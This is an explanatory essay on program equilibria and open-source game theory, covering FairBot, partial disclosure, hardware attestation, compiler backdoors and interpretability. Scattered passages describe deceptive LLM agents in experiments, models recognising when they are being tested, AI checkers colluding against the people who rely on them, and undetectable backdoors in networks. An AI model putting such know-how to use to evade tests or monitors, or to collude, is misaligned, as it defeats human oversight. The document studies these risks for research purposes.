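The problem does not arise when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. All that matters then is how likely each punishment is, not whether two happen at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games that doesn't require shared random numbers. The games include the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and the game in which Player 1 has to punish the right player, where cooperation is stable if ε is below one sixth.

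Even with two players, a single simulation may not deter cheating. In another of their examples, Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. Suppose Player 1's program simulates Player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated Player 2 returns the $4. If Player 2 keeps everything a quarter of the time, it still passes the check three times in four and expects $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning the $4. If Player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if Player 2 returns the $4 in both, Player 2 no longer gains by cheating.

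### Programs that people have written

Alex Mennen ran a one-shot tournament on the LessWrong forum in 2013. Its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample program that simulated its opponent playing against a particular CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did. The program always halts if its opponent does, but an opponent can exploit it by cooperating with that CooperateBot and defecting against every other program.

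*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes a tournament with 21 entries, some of them fairly intricate. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, with the winner biased towards defecting. A tournament this small is weak evidence about which strategies are best, but an entry clearly didn't need to read its opponent's code to win.

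Filan took part in a later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, with limits on program length and running time. Many entries cooperated with any program that contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He admits that this doesn't quite make sense, since a defector can include the string too, but thinks such tricks were better than nothing for entrants who couldn't write anything cleverer.

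### Programs that language models write

Language models can now write and revise such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict behaviour from code. They collected 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate with CooperateBot in all of the first ten rounds. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 87.6% of the strategies correctly. When the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, it still classified 84.2% correctly.

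This method judges an opponent without proving anything or running its code. It works well even when programs are reworded, but the model was wrong about roughly one program in eight, so an agent that acted on such judgements would sometimes cooperate with a defector. The models also did worse on strategies that involve chance, as the ε-grounded FairBot does.

In the main experiment, two agents based on Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs that played each other. A match lasted ten rounds. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got 0. Each program received the opponent's current code as input. After every match, the agents saw the results and each other's code and could write new programs. Each pairing played ten matches, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

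Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their own score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some that they could deceive their opponents. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, but by rewriting their programs between matches. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also got simpler, and many became versions of tit for tat.

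None of the programs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe searched for a proof about its opponent, and the researchers say they left formal verification out of their analysis. One program did use a kind of simulation. A deceptive agent in the Coin Game identified that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It copied that rule into its own program, which used it to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. The program never read the opponent's current code, so its predictions would have failed if the opponent had changed its rule.

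The deceptive agents took some points from the cooperative ones but did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers also modelled a population in which the types that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their own score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. But the model includes only three types of agent, so it does not rule out another program doing better.

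The experiment also provides little evidence about one-shot games. Tit for tat can do well over ten rounds without reading any code, which may be why the agents' programs mostly stopped reading it. In a single round there is no earlier move to copy, so a program has to predict its opponent's move from the opponent's code.

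## What happens when the disclosed code is partial, false or unreadable?

The theorems about FairBot and related programs assume that each program receives the other's complete and genuine code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that agents usually know much less. One agent may be able to question another without seeing its inner workings, or may know only that the same company built them both.

### Beliefs in place of source code

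Duclaux and colleagues model partial disclosure by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. Both designers choose from the same finite list of programs, and a belief assigns a probability to every program on that list. For example, a belief might give probability 0.9 to FairBot and 0.1 to DefectBot.

A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines what a program believes about the opponent's program, given the one the opponent's designer submits. If the map always puts probability 1 on the submitted program, the result is the ordinary open-source game. If it gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the programs receive no information about each other and the designers face the original dilemma.

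FairBot needs a new rule to act on such a belief. The version that Duclaux and colleagues use takes each program in its belief and searches for a proof that that program would cooperate if it assigned probability 1 to facing this FairBot. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least a fixed level α, which they call its caution. With a caution of 0.8, it would cooperate on the belief above, because it finds a proof for FairBot, which has probability 0.9.

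If this FairBot receives that same belief when facing DefectBot, it cooperates and is exploited, even if its proof system is sound. Guessing the opponent correctly may not protect it either, because its proofs are about opponents that know for certain whom they face. A real opponent also receives only a belief, and a cautious one might defect because of that uncertainty.

### The undetectable-deviation theorem

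FairBot and CliqueBot sustain cooperation because a designer who switches to a defecting program changes what her opponent reads. Duclaux and colleagues ask what happens if she can switch without changing it. By their definition, a player has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program X she might submit, every belief μ that X might receive and every action a. Some program X′ on the list has both of these properties:

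1. The opponent receives the same belief about X′ as about X.
2. X′ takes action a when it receives μ.

**If both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game.**

The theorem covers designers who each pick one program, without randomising. To prove it, suppose that X and Y form a program equilibrium in which X takes action a and Y takes action b. Let μ be the belief that X receives about Y, and let a\* be the best action against b.

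1. By assumption, some X′ looks the same as X to the opponent and takes a\* on μ.
2. If the first designer submits X′ instead of X, Y receives the same belief as before and still takes b.
3. Y has not changed, so X′ receives μ and takes a\*.
4. The first designer now gets the payoff for a\* against b. In an equilibrium she cannot gain by switching, so a must already have been a best action against b.

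The same argument shows that b is a best action against a, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, two programs that always play the actions of a Nash equilibrium of the original game are also in equilibrium. The other program ignores its input, so a designer who switches programs can change only her own action, and that never helps her in a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, even if just one player can deviate undetectably. The four steps show that she defects in every program equilibrium, so an opponent who cooperated would get 0 but could get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

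Whether the disclosed information depends on what a program will do matters more than how much players disclose. An opponent could learn a program's author, language and release date, and the designer could still replace the program with a defector that matches on all three.

Duclaux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to testing. If an observer sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the designer can change its behaviour on all other inputs without the observer noticing. Tests deter defection only if the program cannot tell them apart from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to evaluation awareness, where an AI system recognises that someone is testing it.

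### How much transparency eight programs needed

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much cooperation is possible at levels of disclosure between full and none. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected on a cooperator received 3, and the cooperator received −1. The list of programs contained CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CUPOD and four programs that simulate their opponents. One of these four cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot.

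Two kinds of belief were tried. Behavioural beliefs give more probability to programs that act like the one submitted, measured by how many opponents on the list the two programs treat differently. Syntactic beliefs give more probability to programs with similar code, measured by how many edits it takes to turn one into the other.

Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. Identifying one program out of eight takes 3 bits. A transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 of those, leaving about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

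Duclaux and colleagues tested transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, for the six highest levels of caution.

| Caution | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
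| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At 0.48 and above, every population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below 0.48, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a narrow range around 0.14, where they cycled among several programs and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

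A FairBot with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it is certain that its opponent will cooperate, which requires full transparency. At any lower level of transparency, its belief about the opponent leaves some probability on every program, including DefectBot.

The jump at 0.48 results partly from the set-up. A program changes its action only when a total probability crosses its caution level, and with eight programs there are few such crossings. The thresholds also depend on whether a short proof can show that another proof search fails, which is an open question. The figures above assume that it can't. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but when caution is high it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

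A bigger limitation is that designers cannot add programs to the list. The syntactic measure ignores proof budgets, so it would treat a FairBot with a budget of 10 characters, which always defects, as identical to one with an adequate budget. A designer facing a cooperative FairBot would gain a unit by submitting the one that defects. The experiment ruled this out by giving every program the same budget. If the list had included the low-budget FairBot, two ordinary FairBots would not have been an equilibrium at any syntactic transparency below 1.

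Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in preventing cooperation. They have in mind AI agents that check each other's work, where cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on the checks. The designer of such a scheme would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Cooperation from a single number

A program may need very little information about the other program to cooperate, if it is the right information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program sees only one number measuring how different the two programs are. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might infer it from signs such as a shared code base.

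In the main example, each designer chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first program cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

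If both designers choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both programs always cooperate. Suppose one designer lowers her threshold to 1−x, where x is at most 1/2. The gap is now x, so her program cooperates with probability 1−2x and her opponent's with probability 1−x. With the standard payoffs, she gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if her opponent cooperates, so she expects

2x + 2(1−x) = 2,

which is what she had before. She loses if she lowers her threshold further or raises it above 1. The two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium, though only just. If mutual cooperation pays 3 and exploiting a cooperator pays 4, she expects 3−x and loses by any change.

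Oesterheld and colleagues prove that disclosing a single number, which is always 0 or 1, can support every outcome that full disclosure can. The mediator sets it to 0 if both designers submitted the agreed programs and to 1 otherwise, and the agreed programs punish when they receive a 1. In effect, the mediator does the comparison that CliqueBot would have done itself.

Less artificial measures of difference also have a proven advantage. Full disclosure allows many equilibria, some of which favour one player, so the players may fail to settle on the same one. If the measure treats both players alike, is lowest when their programs are identical and meets one further technical condition, then in games like the prisoner's dilemma the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff.

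Cooperation is provably possible, but neural networks did not learn it easily. When Oesterheld and colleagues started two networks with random weights and trained each in turn to do well against the other, the networks generally ended up defecting. Some cooperation survived this process when the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

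### Language models that hear they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models respond to similarity scores. Each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading how similar it was to the other player (for example, 70%). When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

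Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%. These rates come from only ten samples per score.

The models responded almost the same way whichever benchmark the researchers used to compute the score, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random. Three models sometimes cooperated after reading that a score existed but was unavailable. Someone who controlled the score could therefore get such a model to cooperate with a defector.

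Kundu and colleagues describe the models' reasoning with b, the probability that the other player would make the same change of strategy. Under the standard payoffs, a cooperator who switches to defection gets 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3−2b. This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if b is above one half. With b = 0, the players are at an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with b = 1, each player in effect chooses for both.

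This is a graded version of Hofstadter's superrationality, and it faces the usual objection that one player's choice does not cause the other's. In the game that Oesterheld and colleagues study, a designer who submits a less cooperative program changes the score her opponent sees. In the experiment with language models, the score is fixed before the model chooses, so defecting does not change what the other player sees. By the undetectable-deviation theorem, mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. A model that cooperates anyway must treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

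### Players who might give themselves away

Sometimes a player has reason to fear that the other will find out about a defection in time to respond. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) describe two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain r, and being sued costs a larger amount p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion leaks with probability ε. If a plan to sue leaks, the other firm will sue too. On average, suing brings r but costs pε, so a firm does better not to sue if pε is greater than r.

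With the standard payoffs, r is 1 and p is 2, so the risk of a leak has to exceed one half. The same condition applies to b above, because both are the probability that the opponent defects too. But a leak causes the other firm to sue, while similarity only makes the two choices likely to match.

Halpern and Pass's model requires no programs or disclosure, only that each player has a belief about how the other would react if she changed her plan. Halpern and Pass suggest that people may cooperate because guilt shows on their faces, and that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

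Their main theorem determines which strategies remain possible if everyone is rational, each player believes the others would stay rational even if she changed her plan, and so on. It rules out a strategy only if the most that strategy could earn is less than the least some other strategy could earn. Cooperation can earn 2 and defection can earn as little as 1, so cooperation remains possible. Defection also remains possible. The possibility of leaks makes cooperation rational for players with suitable beliefs but does not guarantee that they will have those beliefs.

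### Showing one program and running another

A designer might disclose FairBot's code and run DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues do not discuss this case, but one can infer the outcome from their theorem. Suppose each designer submits one program to show and a hidden one that chooses the action, and the opponent learns only about the program shown. Whatever she submitted, a designer can leave the shown program unchanged and replace the hidden one with a program that always takes the action she wants. Both players therefore have undetectable deviations, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

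Better proofs would not help, because they would be about the disclosed program rather than the one that is playing. Even if only one designer can cheat, she defects in every equilibrium, and so her opponent does too. An honest designer who cannot show that she is running the disclosed code is in the same position as one who cheats.

An imperfect check can still deter a player from substituting different code for the code it disclosed. Suppose an inspection before the game would expose a substitution with probability q, and the opponent would then defect. Under the standard payoffs, a cheat expects 3−2q, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if q is above one half.

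### What commitments and attestation establish

A designer can fix her program's text in advance by publishing its fingerprint, a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a text of any length. For a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint, so she cannot later pass off a different program as the original.

Commitments are useful when designers can't exchange code at the same moment. If one goes first, the other can read her program and write one that exploits it. With commitments, both designers publish a hash of their code before either reveals the code itself. Each adds a random string to her code before hashing it, so that the other can't identify the program by hashing likely candidates. But a commitment only shows that a designer settled on a text, and her computer may be running a different program.

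Hardware attestation is meant to close this gap. A suitable processor computes a program's fingerprint as it loads and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. The opponent checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the disclosed code. If both checks pass, the signature on the disclosed code's fingerprint came from a genuine key. To conclude that the program is running, the opponent must also trust that the manufacturer designed the chip properly, that no one has extracted the key and that other software cannot alter the program once it has loaded.

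These are substantial assumptions when the opponent owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on this type of protection in recent Intel and AMD server processors. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic and used it to recover secret keys, including keys for signing attestations. The attack requires physical access, which a designer has if she runs the program on her own computer.

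A player could also fake an attestation by forging its signature mathematically. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptographic systems. The agencies said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency wants operators of sensitive systems to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic has also found a method that quantum computers could use against some of this newer encryption, though the threat is still largely hypothetical. These announcements aren't specifically about attestation, but a player who relies on a signature has to consider whether a more capable opponent could forge it.

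Even a genuine attestation doesn't show that the designer acts on the program's output. A designer could run FairBot on an attested chip, ignore its output and defect. To prevent this, the chip has to sign the action as well, and the rules have to accept only signed actions. It is simpler for a neutral referee to run both programs, as tournament organisers do, though the players then have to trust the referee instead of each other's hardware.

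An attestation also describes the program only as it was when it loaded. If the program can download new instructions, its fingerprint is weak evidence of what it will do later. In a one-shot game, the program only has to stay the same until it has acted. Agents that deal with each other for months would have to verify every update, or prove that updates cannot change the behaviour that matters.

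To check AI companies, outsiders currently rely more on inspectors than on chips. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. Depending on their task, the assessors get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion.

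Inspectors inside a company can compare its documents with what its computers are running, which someone who only reads the published code cannot do. Everyone else has to trust the inspectors, whose findings may go out of date after they leave.

### Clean source code and a dishonest compiler

Computers run machine code, which people rarely read. A program called a compiler produces it from source code. In his Turing Award lecture of 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could make the two disagree without leaving any trace in the source code:

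1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Compile the altered source code, install the result as the official compiler and restore the original source code.

The source code of both the password program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the installed version, which puts both changes back. The second change uses quining, as CliqueBot does.

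A designer could use the same trick to disclose FairBot's genuine source code, along with clean source code for her compiler, and still run a program that defects. Her opponent might correctly prove from the source code that FairBot cooperates and be exploited anyway. If the chip attests to the machine code, the opponent can compile the disclosed source code herself and compare fingerprints, but she then relies on her own compiler. David A. Wheeler later developed a way to test a compiler with a second, unrelated one, so an attacker would have to corrupt both.

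### Code that everyone can copy and nobody can read

Suppose the disclosed code is complete and genuine, but the player is a neural network. Its code is a fairly short program for multiplying and adding, plus billions of numbers, called weights, that were set by training rather than by a programmer. The weights determine the network's behaviour exactly, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. But FairBot has to prove that the network will cooperate with it.

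If the network's output is not random, a written record of its calculation would serve as a proof, but a very long one. A network that uses 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for every word or part of a word it produces, and it may write pages of reasoning before it acts. A shorter proof would have to exploit some regularity in the weights.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues found such proofs for small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so checking a range of inputs can involve up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. They also proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

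Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each network picks the largest of a few numbers. The shorter proofs relied on understanding how the networks reach their answers. A short proof about a large language model would probably require a similar understanding of a far more complicated mechanism.

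Mechanistic interpretability tries to gain that understanding by reverse-engineering networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, then for combinations of neurons that did. The second approach looked promising in small networks. But in real language models, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text.

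The largest interpretability teams have since lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of how networks operate, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

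One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An opponent that reads only a model's stated reasons would miss more and more of what determines the model's action.

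Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text are a partial substitute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. An observer needs this information to judge whether a test result will carry over to the real game.

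The descriptions are still not proofs. Anthropic explains that nobody can check their accuracy directly, because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so researchers have to use successful reconstruction as indirect evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Lindsey's team uses such tools in monitoring but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

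Other recent work suggests that networks are easier to read than researchers had thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks this is an important advance but that some reactions were overexcited. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, says nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' closed models.

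Knowing what most neurons do would help an opponent look for signs of defection, but FairBot has to verify one particular action. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a model raised its error by only 2.9%. An explanation that ignored this activity would be right about most of what the model does, but the exceptions might include how it plays against FairBot.

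A dishonest designer could also make her network hard to read. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone training certain simple networks can plant a back door that no efficient method can detect, even with access to all the weights, provided that some problems used in cryptography are as hard as they seem. The designer would still have to get the back door's trigger into the network's input. If she managed that, her network could deviate in a way that no opponent with limited computing power could detect, even with full disclosure.

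A designer who wants to be trusted can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the network inside a short, readable program. The program follows FairBot's rule, except that when it finds no proof, it does whatever the network recommends instead of defecting. An opponent can treat the network's recommendation as an unknown extra input, as Oesterheld did with random bits, so its proofs need not mention the weights. Since the program provably cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, it cooperates with FairBot by the usual Löbian argument. The designer still has to show that this program is actually running, and the program is exploitable if the network sometimes recommends cooperating with a defector.

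This would not be enough if cooperating meant, for example, keeping to an agreement in good faith for a year, because the short program would have to recognise good faith and the opponent would again have to judge the network itself.

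## Does open code lead designers to choose cooperation, and in which games?

Löb's theorem explains why two FairBots cooperate once designers have submitted them, but not why a self-interested designer would submit FairBot instead of DefectBot, even if everyone's code is complete, genuine and easy to read.

Two FairBots are a program equilibrium, but so are two DefectBots. Duclaux and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, so mutual defection remains stable even though open code can make cooperation stable too.

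A designer's best choice depends on which programs she expects to face. Under the standard payoffs, FairBot earns one unit more than DefectBot against another FairBot, one unit less against CooperateBot, and the same against DefectBot. If these three are the only possible opponents, she should submit FairBot whenever she thinks she is more likely to face FairBot than CooperateBot.

This assumes that computation time doesn't affect payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) instead discounts payoffs according to how long the programs run. Suppose, more simply, that each designer's payoff falls slightly with the time her own program uses. Against FairBot, she then does better with CooperateBot than with FairBot, because CooperateBot also gets 2 but skips the proof search. Two FairBots are therefore no longer an equilibrium, and if she switches to CooperateBot,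 the other designer does best with DefectBot. Two CliqueBots are still an equilibrium, as long as comparing the texts lowers the payoff by less than 1, because CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot.

Critch and colleagues think we need to understand how the programs behave before we study which ones designers would choose. If designers can't predict the outcome of a single match, it makes little sense to model their choices as an equilibrium. Someone who expects two FairBots to defect against each other, as most of the researchers' audiences did, has no reason to submit one.

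### What the folk theorems allow

A player's minimax value is the most she can get when the other player does everything possible to hold her payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because she can always defect. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibria:

**A pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if some pair of strategies produces it and each player gets at least her minimax value.**

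The strategies may be random, as long as each player randomises independently. The proof generalises CliqueBot. Both designers submit the same program, which contains an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment. If the two submitted texts match, the program plays its player's agreed strategy. If they differ, it plays the punishment, which holds the other player to her minimax value, so she cannot gain by submitting a different program.

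Mutual cooperation meets the condition, but so do very unequal agreements. Suppose the agreement is that Column always cooperates and Row cooperates half the time. Row's expected payoff is 2.5 and Column's is 1. Column's designer gains nothing by switching, since the punishment also leaves her with 1. The agreement is therefore a program equilibrium, and Row gets all the benefit of open code.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extended the result to strategies that use shared randomness. One of their examples shows why this matters:

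| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players do best on average if exactly one of them fights, and tossing a coin to decide which would give each an expected payoff of 5. Two exact copies of a deterministic program can't arrange for only one to fight, because they receive the same input and so take the same action. Programs that randomise independently do somewhat better. If each fights with probability q, each has an expected payoff of 2q² + 10q(1−q), which is at most 3.125.

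In Kalai and colleagues' scheme, each designer submits a plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the programs add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. Under a plan for equal shares, Row fights if the result is below one half, and Column fights otherwise. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback action, which here is to fight. A designer who picks her number uniformly at random makes every result equally likely, whatever number the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. Each designer's expected payoff is 5, and a designer who submits a different plan gets at most 2.

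The scheme fails if a program can read its opponent's number and then choose its own to win the draw, as an ordinary program in an open-source game could. Kalai and colleagues rule this out by restricting what the programs may respond to. For real contracts, they suggest sealed envelopes or a cryptographic substitute. Each player secretly chooses whether to multiply two or three large prime numbers, then openly submits the product. In practice, nobody else can work out how many primes she used, but she can reveal it later by giving the factors.

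Agreements that benefit the players can harm other people. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that when sellers promise to match any competitor's price, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for every seller.

The folk theorems identify the outcomes that are stable once both designers expect them, but there are usually infinitely many, and the theorems give no basis for choosing among them. Kalai and colleagues compare the designers to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts. Each signs one, and the sale goes through only if both have signed the same one. They think a non-binding conversation beforehand would usually solve this problem. But designers who can talk beforehand could also agree to submit CliqueBot, so FairBot is most useful to those who can't.

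### Which programs take over a population

Another way to choose among equilibria is to ask which one a population would reach if successful programs became more common. Duclaux and colleagues did this with the eight programs from their partial-transparency experiments, this time letting every program read its opponent's full code. As before, each program scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other lost 1.

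When designers can choose a program at random, there are infinitely many equilibria. All of them are mixtures of 21 "extreme" equilibria, which fall into three separate groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| **Full defection** | 4 | 0 | 0 |

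In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both designers submit bounded FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. CooperateBot can be part of the mixture, but if designers submit it with probability c and FairBot otherwise, DefectBot earns 3c against them. When c is above two thirds, that is more than the 2 they get from mutual cooperation. FairBot is the only one of the eight programs that cooperates with its own copy and can't be exploited by any of the others.

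The researchers then started 1,000 simulated populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all of them reached full cooperation. FairBot was the sole survivor in only eight. In 955, it coexisted with CooperateBot and with TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. The three programs cooperate with one another, so they earn the same and none displaces the others.

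Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with other lists of programs. They also repeated it with the original list but the opposite assumption about two of FairBot's matches. The outcomes of those matches depend on whether a short proof can show that another proof search fails, which is an open question.

| Programs admitted | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| **The original eight** | 100% |
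| **Seven, without CUPOD** | 100% |
| **Ten, with two "troll" programs added** | 97.5% |
| **Twelve, with CIMCIC and its mirror image also added** | 100% |
| **The original eight, with the two open outcomes reversed** | 95.9% |

One of the trolls cooperates with every program except FairBot. DefectBot scores 3 against it and FairBot scores 0, so FairBot can become very rare before the troll dies out. FairBot is then surrounded by defectors and outscores them only when it meets another FairBot. That almost never happens, so FairBot recovers extremely slowly. In the run with trolls, 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

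These results are good evidence that FairBot can spread when it starts with a reasonable share. They are weaker evidence about a population where nearly everyone already submits DefectBot, because random starting shares gave FairBot an eighth of the population on average. The simulation also imposes no payoff penalty for proof searches and adds no new programs after the start. Even a small penalty for computing would favour CooperateBot over FairBot in a cooperative population, and DefectBot could return once CooperateBot was common enough.

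Critch and colleagues asked when a population that contains FairBots will evolve until every program rewards cooperation that it can verify. The simulated populations usually did not reach that point. TitForTatBot survived in most of them, although it defects against two of the eight original programs even though they cooperate with it. Both of those programs had died out, so this defection did not occur in the final populations.

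### When designers want different agreements

In the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot defects against a defector, which is also its best reply. But in many other games, a player who refuses an unfair demand hurts herself too.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants must choose a meeting time. The two people meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

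| | Column chooses Slot 1 | Column chooses Slot 2 | Column chooses Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A designer could adapt FairBot to this game by having her program choose a target slot if it proves that the other program will choose it, and a default slot otherwise. If both programs have the same target, whether Slot 1 or Slot 2, the usual argument from Löb's theorem shows that they will both choose it. The theorem thus lets the programs coordinate on either slot, but it can't determine which one the designers should target.

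Suppose Row's designer makes Slot 1 both the target and the default, and Column's designer does the same with Slot 2. Each program then chooses its designer's favourite slot whatever it proves, so both designers get 0. If both programs had defaulted to Slot 3 instead, neither would have found the proof it searched for, so both would have chosen Slot 3 and each designer would have got 1.

Reading the opponent's code doesn't prevent the clash, because the designers choose their programs before seeing what the other side will submit. Suppose each designer expects the other to submit a program that picks its designer's favourite slot but switches if the opposing program always picks the other one. Each designer then does best by submitting a program that always picks their own favourite. If both do this, the programs pick different slots and nobody meets, even though each can read the other's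 code.

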